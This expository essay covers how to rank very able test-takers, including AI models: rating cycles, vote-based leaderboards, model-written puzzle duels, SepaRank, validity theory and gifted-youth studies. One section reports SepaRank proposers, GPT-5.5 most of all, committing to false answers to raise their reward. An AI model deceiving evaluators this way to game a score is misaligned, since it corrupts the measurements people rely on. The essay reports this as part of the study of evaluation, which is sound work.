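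A single rating also assumes that results are consistent across opponents. If A scores 76% against B, and B scores 76% against C, A should score 91% against C. Suppose instead that C scores 76% against A. The three form a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors, and no order of strength can describe them. Their ratings are equal when each plays the others equally often, but they separate if a copy of B joins the pool and scores 50% against the original:

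| | Average score among A, B and C | Average score after a copy of B joins |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 59% |
| B | 50% | 50% |
| C | 50% | 41% |

C now ranks last and A first, although nobody's play has changed and C still usually beats A. Testers can look for cycles by comparing each pair's results with what the ratings predict.

A cycle of this kind exists in the board game Go. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary program to exploit weaknesses in KataGo, which plays at a superhuman level. Human amateurs could easily beat the adversary, but later versions of it beat KataGo in more than 90% of games. KataGo would get a low rating in a pool with many such opponents, even though it beats nearly every person who plays it normally.

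Draws become more common as players approach perfect play. Two adults who know noughts and crosses will draw every game, so no number of games can rank them. Chess has not reached that point, but 84% of the games between AlphaZero and Stockfish were draws. Organisers of computer tournaments often choose openings that give one side an advantage, and have each pair of programs play every opening from both sides. This produces more wins but ranks the programs by how well they play from those openings.

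Draws also make the distances uncertain. The Bradley–Terry model does not allow for draws, as *Paired comparisons with ties* points out, so testers must either extend it or use a convention such as counting a draw as half a win for each side. AlphaZero ranks first either way, but its lead is 52 points with that convention and about 565 if only the 161 games with a winner count.

A contest may also not measure the ability the tester is interested in. A chess rating is excellent evidence of strength at chess, but it doesn't show how well a player does other things. The chess program Stockfish would beat any doctor at chess but cannot diagnose an illness. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that excellent performance on one type of task doesn't justify assuming broad ability elsewhere.

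### When votes decide the winner

Most useful work has no rule that decides the winner. On Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard for language models, a person enters a request, sees answers from two models without knowing which model wrote which, and votes for the answer they think is better. The leaderboard calculates ratings from these votes much as chess ratings are calculated from games, but a vote shows only which answer someone preferred.

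Suppose A answers 95 of 100 hard questions correctly, and B answers 80 of those 95 correctly and no others. When voters notice a mistake that only B made, they all choose A. Otherwise they choose by style, and 55% prefer B's. If they notice B's mistake on all 15 questions that only A gets right, A wins 53% of the votes. If they notice only five of the 15, A wins 48% and B ranks first. A comes first only if voters notice at least ten. Collecting more votes would reduce the random error in these percentages, but it would not correct a ranking that puts B first.

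The voters' competence therefore limits the ranking again, although they don't need to be able to write the better answer. Someone who cannot program can see which of two programs works. Testers can adjust votes for known influences such as length and formatting, but that doesn't reveal mistakes the voters missed. Thurstone's own examples posed less of a problem, since adults can judge children's drawings. Even there, he warned against using a group with opposing prejudices about what they were comparing.

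Some leaderboards replace the voters with AI models. Xu and colleagues give Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval as examples. AI voters are cheaper and may catch more mistakes, but a model that shares B's errors will miss them too, and its votes will produce ratings that are just as precise.

### Duels with puzzles

Test-takers can also compete by setting one another questions. In 1535 the mathematicians Niccolò Tartaglia and Antonio Maria Fior each set the other 30 problems, and whoever solved more within 50 days would win. Tartaglia solved all 30 and Fior solved none. Tartaglia had found a method for cubic equations that he had not published, but spectators could check his solutions without knowing the method.

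*The Token Games* (Henniger and Poesia, 2026) uses this format to rank language models. A puzzle is a piece of code that returns true or false, and a solution is any input that makes it return true. If the puzzle author's own solution fails, the opponent gets the point. If it works and the opponent finds no solution, the puzzle author gets the point. If both succeed, the round is a draw. Running the code settles every round, so nobody has to understand the puzzle.

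Eighteen models played 918 duels of 14 rounds each. GPT-5.4 finished first, about 300 Elo points ahead of GPT-5.5. The two solved almost the same share of their opponents' valid puzzles (98.9% and 97.6%), but GPT-5.4 won 60% of the rounds in which it wrote the puzzle, while GPT-5.5 won 38%. Nearly half of GPT-5.4's puzzles involved hashing, which scrambles an input in a way that is easy to compute and hard to reverse. An author who picks the input first therefore knows a solution that is hard for the opponent to find, just as someone who multiplies two primes already knows the factors of the product.

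To check whether the puzzles depended on secrets known only to their authors, Henniger and Poesia had each author try their own puzzles again without notes. The reported figures imply that the authors solved more than three quarters of the puzzles that had defeated an opponent, so most wins didn't depend on a secret. But the puzzles that neither author nor opponent could solve came mainly from the strongest authors, so secrets could still have affected the order at the top. Henniger and Poesia attribute these cases to the puzzles' difficulty, but a puzzle with a secret solution would give the same result.

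In MathDuels, the test by Xu and colleagues, 19 models each wrote 30 mathematics problems and tried to solve everyone else's. GPT-5.4 was the best solver and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro the best author:

| | Solving | Writing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2214 | 1624 | 1919 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2268 | 1473 | 1870 |

Gemini comes first because Xu and colleagues weight the two ratings equally. GPT-5.4 would come first if solving counted for more than about 74% of the total. The two models' margins of error overlap in any case.

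Contests of this kind can get harder as stronger test-takers join, because the test-takers write the questions. In MathDuels, 28% of the problems written by the two newest models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, went unsolved by at least one of the three best older solvers, compared with 8% of the problems written by the other models. However, 39% of all the problems were solved by every model other than the one that wrote them, so these were useless for ranking.

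Unlike the puzzles, the mathematics problems need a judge. When a solver's answer differed from that of the problem's author, GPT-5.4 decided which was right or whether to discard the problem, although it was also a contestant. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with GPT-5.4 on whether to keep the problem in 97.5% of 414 cases. That is reassuring, but Gemini was a contestant too, and the two models may share errors. If every solver repeated the author's mistake, the judge never checked the answer. Marro and colleagues reduce the conflict of interest by excluding the two models in a dispute from judging it.

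### SepaRank

SepaRank, which Han, Moschopoulos and colleagues introduced in July 2026, has no judge. One model, the proposer, writes a yes-or-no question and commits to an answer that the other models, the solvers, can't see. Each solver gives a probability that the committed answer is "yes". The proposer's reward is the variance of these probabilities. Each solver's penalty is its Brier loss, the squared distance between its forecast and the committed answer.

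| Question | Four solvers' probabilities | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| everyone knows the answer | 99%, 99%, 99%, 99% | 0 |
| only the proposer can know | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 0 |
| two solvers can work it out | 95%, 95%, 50%, 50% | 0.05 |

The proposer earns nothing by asking whether a number it has secretly chosen is even, because sensible solvers all answer 50%. The best questions are ones that only some solvers can answer. If the committed answer to the last question is "yes", the two solvers who worked it out each have a loss of 0.0025, and the others each have a loss of 0.25.

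A proposer could increase the spread artificially by joining many questions into one. Suppose one solver is 99% sure of each of 20 independent statements and another is 90% sure. They should then give probabilities of 82% and 12% that all 20 are true. Han and colleagues think this may be a legitimate way to make a question harder, though none of the models did it. Proposers can also earn rewards by separating weak models from strong ones, which doesn't help rank the best. The researchers suggest choosing strong solvers more often as the game goes on.

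Han and colleagues tested 11 models from five companies, using the lowest reasoning settings to save money. In each round, every model proposed one problem, and five of the others answered it. The models played ten games of 20 rounds in each of two versions. In one version the proposer wrote a Python program and committed to its output, and in the other it wrote a question in English. The researchers put the proposing and solving scores on a common scale and gave them equal weight.

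GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 took the top two places in both versions, and GPT-4o mini came last. It leaned towards the wrong answer 40% of the time, often with high confidence, and its average loss of 0.388 was worse than the 0.25 it would have had by always answering 50%. The two versions ranked the models similarly, but the one with programs separated them more clearly.

SepaRank scores had a correlation of +0.94 with the models' average scores on other benchmarks, and of +0.61 to +0.95 with their scores on single benchmarks. These correlations are impressive for a test without an answer key or a judge, but the pool ran from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5.5, and such a wide range of ability makes high correlations easy to get. The margins of error were also wide, so the result is weak evidence about models that are close together.

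### Reasoning or predicting the other players

Han and colleagues also found that, in the version with programs, proposers committed to the program's real output 87% of the time but earned 2.4 times as much for proposing when they committed to a false one. One possible reason is that some solvers worked out what the program would do while others expected a trick, which spread the solvers' probabilities apart.

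A false commitment has the same effect as a wrong answer in an answer key, except that the proposer put it there and can benefit from it. If the program's output is "yes" and the proposer commits to "no", a solver who works out the output and reports a 95% probability of "yes" has a loss of 0.90, which is worse than the 0.25 of a solver who can't follow the program and reports 50%.

Solvers who worked out the program still did better on average. If 87% of commitments are true, a solver who is certain of the output should report 87% for it, and will have an average loss of 0.11. A solver who has no idea can't do better than 0.25. If half the commitments were false, knowing the output wouldn't help, so everyone should report 50%, and the proposers would gain nothing either. Proposers therefore gain from lying only while some solvers still trust them.

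The proposing scores are harder to defend as a measure of reasoning. GPT-5.5 ranked first but was also the least honest proposer, alternating true and false commitments on the same type of question. In the contests that used programs, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 ranked lower than Han and colleagues expected. It committed to the true output 97.5% of the time and put comments in 92% of its programs, often explaining the calculation step by step. Its low score may be due more to this helpfulness than to weak reasoning.

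In another trial, where the models could reason at length before answering and see who had written each question, some models responded to the game in intelligent ways that had little to do with answering the question. Qwen 3.7-Max decided to answer one proposer with 50% because that proposer had asked whether 2 + 2 equals 4 and committed to "no". GPT-5.5 noticed that another proposer's commitments depended on whether the statement was true of that proposer, and used this pattern to predict the next commitment.

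Han and colleagues count predicting other players as part of what they want to measure, because a proposer has to understand a group to write a question that divides it. By that definition, the score can be valid even when a model wins by deception. If the score is used to measure mathematical or scientific reasoning, however, a large part of it may reflect skill at predicting other players instead. The score's correlation with other benchmarks can't show how large that part is, since better models may be better at both reasoning and prediction.

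In the version with programs, a tester could check the ranking directly by running every program, recalculating the solvers' losses using the real outputs, and seeing whether the ranking changes. Models would need to know beforehand that the real output counts, because a solver that expects a lie will report something other than what it thinks the program does. The real outputs would bring back an answer key, but one supplied by a computer.

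### A test that people can check but not answer

A system far more able than people could also show that it is by setting them a test. *Measuring ASI*, an essay on artificial superintelligence, proposes asking an AI system to write test questions that human experts can't answer even with their usual tools. The system must have the answers, and people must be able to check them easily. For example, the test could require a proof of a conjecture that no human has proved.

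The essay describes a trial with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, both of which stated that they were not superintelligent. Gemini asked people to find a particular 20-word sentence that it had made up to fit certain numerical rules. Claude listed ten words that supposedly followed a hidden rule, then found that the first word broke the rule it gave. Most of their questions depended on information the examinee didn't have, so an addendum requires the system to solve its own test without the key. Henniger and Poesia similarly had puzzle authors solve their own puzzles again without notes.

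With that condition, passing would be strong evidence of superior ability in the subject of the test. OpenAI's Lean proofs of open problems already come close, except that people chose the questions. Showing that experts can't answer a new question would be harder, because they may never have tried. A system could also fail because its best abilities are in subjects where people can't easily check the answers.

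Passing would put a system above people on those questions, but it would not rank two systems that both passed. Those two systems could set tests for each other, as Tartaglia and Fior did.

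## Checking the finished ranking against outside evidence

Answer keys, judges, votes and duels all rank test-takers, whether or not the ranking means anything. A tester needs evidence from outside the scores to call the ranking valid. Testing theorists disagree about what that evidence has to show.

### Two views of validity

The American testing theorists Samuel Messick and Michael Kane treated validity as an argument for a particular interpretation of the scores. The tester states the interpretation, lists the assumptions needed to get to it from the answers, and gathers evidence for each one. The dominant view in the profession follows this approach and treats validity as a property of the interpretation rather than the test.

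*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) proposes a simpler definition, that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A correlation between the attribute and the scores isn't enough. Among children of mixed ages, height correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age, but a tape measure isn't a valid vocabulary test, because differences in vocabulary don't cause differences in height.

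Under the definition, validity is a property of the test and doesn't depend on what anyone knows about it. As Truong and Koyejo (2025) point out in *AI Measurement Science*, a test can therefore be invalid despite strong evidence that it is valid, or valid with little evidence to show it.

The two views differ most when nobody can judge the best answers. Under Borsboom's definition, a factoring test built from secret primes can be valid even if no person could find the factors, provided that skill at factoring produces the marks. Under Messick's and Kane's view, the tester still has to support that assumption, for instance by ruling out that some test-takers had more computers. If the tester can't, the claim that the test ranks people by skill is unjustified, even if the ranking happens to be right.

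By 1990 the grandmasters in Manheim's imagined chess trial would have had 20 years of sensible rankings to support their method, but only for programs weaker than themselves. They would have needed new evidence to defend their grades for stronger programs.

To justify a ranking, Borsboom's definition also needs the condition that more ability leads to a higher score within the test-takers' range of ability. Daniel Lowen's ability caused his score on the pyramid question, for example, but it caused him to lose the mark.

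Truong and Koyejo divide the argument for a score into a claim, the data, a warrant that connects them, and backing for the warrant. In their example, a model has answered 47 of 60 questions correctly, and the claim is that its ability is 2.3. The backing is that experts wrote the questions, the statistical model fits, and the estimates are stable across sets of questions. The experts' knowledge is weaker support when the test-taker knows more than they do. The statistical model can fit, and the estimates can be stable, even if the answer key repeats one mistake throughout.

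### Agreement with other tests

The simplest outside check is to compare the ranking with another test's. A high correlation across a wide range of test-takers, like SepaRank's with other benchmarks, doesn't rule out complete disagreement at the top. If two tests rank 20 models identically except that they put the best five in opposite orders, the rank correlation is still 0.97.

Two tests may also agree because they share a format. A tester can detect this with a multitrait–multimethod matrix, which compares the correlations between several abilities, each measured by several methods. Wai and Brown (2021) propose using it to separate creativity from other mental abilities in *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*. For example, a tester could examine mathematics and law, each with multiple-choice questions and with written answers. If the two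 multiple-choice tests correlate at 0.5 and the two mathematics tests at 0.2, the scores reflect the format more than the subject.

Checking a ranking against another method only helps if the two methods go wrong in different ways. Two mathematics tests with different formats can still have answer keys written by people who learned the same mistake. Both tests can also be too easy to separate the best test-takers, in which case both will rank them as tied.

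Disagreement between a new test and older ones is just as hard to interpret. The new test could rank the top systems differently because it measures them better or because it is a bad test, and we can't tell which from the older tests.

### What gifted children went on to do

A ranking gains more support if it predicts achievements that were not used to make it. For people at the top of the range, the main evidence comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which grew out of Julian Stanley's use of the SAT with 12- and 13-year-olds. It has followed more than 5,000 people, most of them chosen at about that age.

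*Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2006) reports that 20 years after the test, 30% of the participants who had scored at least 500 on the mathematical or verbal part had earned a doctorate, counting degrees in law and medicine. Among those who had scored at least 700, the share was 50%, compared with 1% of the whole US population.

These groups took the test in different years, which could explain some of the difference. *Creativity and Occupational Accomplishments Among Intellectually Precocious Youths* (Wai, Lubinski and Benbow, 2005) therefore compared higher and lower scorers within the same groups, using 1,243 boys and 732 girls in the top 1%. The top quarter had averaged 620 on the mathematics part and the bottom quarter 455. The top quarter did better on every outcome, including doctorates, patents, income and tenure at a leading university.

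*Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* studied 1,586 participants and found that, among people whose highest degree was at the same level, the share with a patent or a scientific publication rose with their test score at age 13. This suggests that the link between scores and these achievements isn't only due to high scores getting people into graduate school.

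A separate programme at Duke University found similar outcomes among children who scored in the top one in 10,000. In *Intellectual Precocity* (2021), Lubinski and Benbow report that 37% of the 259 Duke participants earned doctorates, compared with 44% of the 320 in Stanley's study. In the Duke group 9% earned patents, compared with 15% in Stanley's.

The same children would have been hard to tell apart by their SAT scores at 17, when nearly all of them would have scored near the maximum. *Contrasting Intellectual Patterns Predict Creativity in the Arts and Sciences* (Park, 2007) reports that science and engineering professors often remark that SAT mathematics scores "don't mean much", because all their applicants score in the top 700s. When a test fails to predict success among the very able, the reason may be its ceiling, so the failure doesn't show that they are equally able or that further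 ability makes no difference.

The study is strong evidence that a hard enough test can find meaningful differences within the top 1%, but only between groups. If we pick one person at random from those who scored at least 500 and one from those who scored at least 700, there is a 35% chance that only the second has a doctorate, a 15% chance that only the first does, and a 50% chance that both or neither do. Between 18% and 23% of participants, depending on the group, didn't respond to the 20-year survey, and successful people may have been more willing to reply.

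Achievements also have causes other than ability. The study offered its participants educational services, and a very high score may bring opportunities whatever the test measures. In *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (2017), Bell, Chetty and colleagues linked patent and tax records and found that children from the richest 1% of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as those from families with below-median income. In Park's sample of 2,409, 10.6% of the men and 1.3% of the women had patents. The men's average test score was 0.4 standard deviations higher, but men also more often went into engineering and the physical sciences, where patents are common. A tester who treated patents as a pure measure of ability would underrate people who chose careers in which patents are rare.

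The children were ahead of their age group in mathematics, but probably few were better at it than the adults who wrote the SAT. The results therefore support above-level testing and provide little evidence about whether a test can rank people who know more than its writers.

Lubinski and Benbow waited two decades for their results, far longer than an AI model is likely to stay in use. Testers of AI can instead predict results on unfamiliar benchmarks, as ADeLe has been used to do, but those benchmarks also depend on answer keys. Effective medicines and proofs of open problems would be better evidence, if developers reported failures as well as successes.

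### Changing the items, the graders or the sample

A tester can also change one part of the procedure and rank the test-takers again. Usually the tester splits the items at random into two halves and checks whether both give the same order. This can show that a ranking was due to luck, but it can't reveal an error that affects the whole test. For example, with Omni-Judge as the grader, almost any random half of the Omni-MATH problems would have put Kimi ahead of Gemini, although Gemini came first when GPT-5 mini did the grading.

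The tester learns the most by changing the part most likely to be wrong. If the answer key is in doubt, a second group of experts with different training should write another without seeing the first. If the calibration is in doubt, the tester should leave out a whole family of models at once.

### Confidence intervals for ranks

Published rankings often give a margin of error for each score but none for the rank. Al Mohamad, Goeman and van Zwet (2018), in *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks With Application to Ranking Institutions*, calculate a range of possible ranks by comparing every pair. If two of ten test-takers score significantly higher than A and five score significantly lower, A's rank is between 3 and 5. Two scores differ significantly if

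difference > q × √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

where SE₁ and SE₂ are their standard errors. For a single comparison at the 95% level, q is 1.96. But 50 models form 1,225 pairs, and if all 50 were equally able, about 61 pairs would pass that threshold by chance. Al Mohamad and colleagues therefore use a higher threshold, from a test by the statistician John Tukey, which gives at least a 95% chance that all the ranges are right at once. With five test-takers, q is 2.73.

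The table applies both thresholds to five models that each answered 400 questions.

| Model | Score | Possible ranks, each pair tested alone | Possible ranks, all pairs together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1–2 | 1–3 |
| B | 86% | 1–4 | 1–4 |
| C | 84% | 2–4 | 1–4 |
| D | 83% | 2–4 | 2–4 |
| E | 70% | 5 | 5 |

A's lead over C is about 2.5 times its standard error, which meets the lower threshold but not the higher one, so A, B or C could be the best of the five. The calculation treats the models' results as independent. If the models all answered the same questions, a paired comparison would usually give narrower ranges.

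Al Mohamad and colleagues also tested an older simulation method and found that its ranges were too narrow when the true scores were close together, as they often are at the top of an AI leaderboard. Methods of this kind cannot correct a bias in the answer key.

### An experiment with a known order

All these checks compare a ranking with something that could also be wrong. A more direct experiment would use a field where the test-takers' true order is known independently, and have the test made by people or programs chosen because they are weaker than the test-takers.

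An experimenter could run this check with 12 chess programs, ranging from club level to far above any person, whose order is already known from thousands of games. Three players, rated about 1400, 1800 and 2200, would each write a test by choosing 200 positions and recording the move they think is best in each, without a computer's help. All 12 programs would take all three tests. For each test, the experimenter would count how many pairs of programs it put in the right order, using only pairs in which both programs were stronger than the test's author. Including weaker programs would make the test look better than it is at ranking programs stronger than its author.

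A fourth test, made by the strongest available program, would serve as a control. If that test also failed to order the programs, 200 positions would be too few, and the other tests' failures might not be due to their weaker authors. The experimenter could also have the strong program write the key for the weakest player's positions, and the weakest player write the key for the strong program's positions, to see whether the questions or the answers caused the failures.

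If 20% of the positions have wrong keys and the stronger program leads by 5 percentage points on the rest, the earlier condition for a reversal implies that the weaker program can score higher overall only if it repeats the author's mistakes much more often. On the miskeyed positions, its rate of repeating them must be more than 20 percentage points above the stronger program's. The experiment would show whether differences that large occur.

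A similar experiment with language models would take few resources. An old model would write and answer 500 problems that a program can solve exactly. Newer models would attempt the problems, and the experimenter would score their responses twice, once against the old model's answers and once against the program's.

Guid, Perez and Bratko came close to this design by reducing their chess program's search depth, as did Marro and colleagues by using GPT-3.5 as the judge, but both changes weakened only the grader. The chess study also had no true order to compare its ranking with, because many of the champions never played one another. It therefore showed that the ranking was stable, but not that it was correct.

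Even a clear result in chess might not apply to medicine or law. Language models learn from what experts have written, so they may share far more of the experts' mistakes than a chess program shares with a club player.

### Questions to ask about a published ranking

Truong and Koyejo ask four things of an AI ranking: what ability the test measures, whether one number can describe it, whether the order would change with other questions, and how large the measurement error is. None of these directly asks who decided the right answers. A reader who has to judge a ranking of very able test-takers could ask:

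1. What does a higher place mean, and does it belong to the model alone or to the model with its tools and token limit?
2. How did the author get the right answers, and would that method still work for a question the author couldn't solve?
3. Did anyone check a random sample of the key, including items that looked sound?
4. How many items separate the top two? If the answer is three, a few wrong keys could decide the order.
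5. Could the author or judge share mistakes with some of the test-takers, for example because they come from the same company or learned from the same sources?
6. Did the top places stay the same with a different judge or a separately written key?
7. Which ranks are possible for each test-taker when all the pairs are compared together?
8. What later result would show that the order is wrong, and has anyone looked for it?
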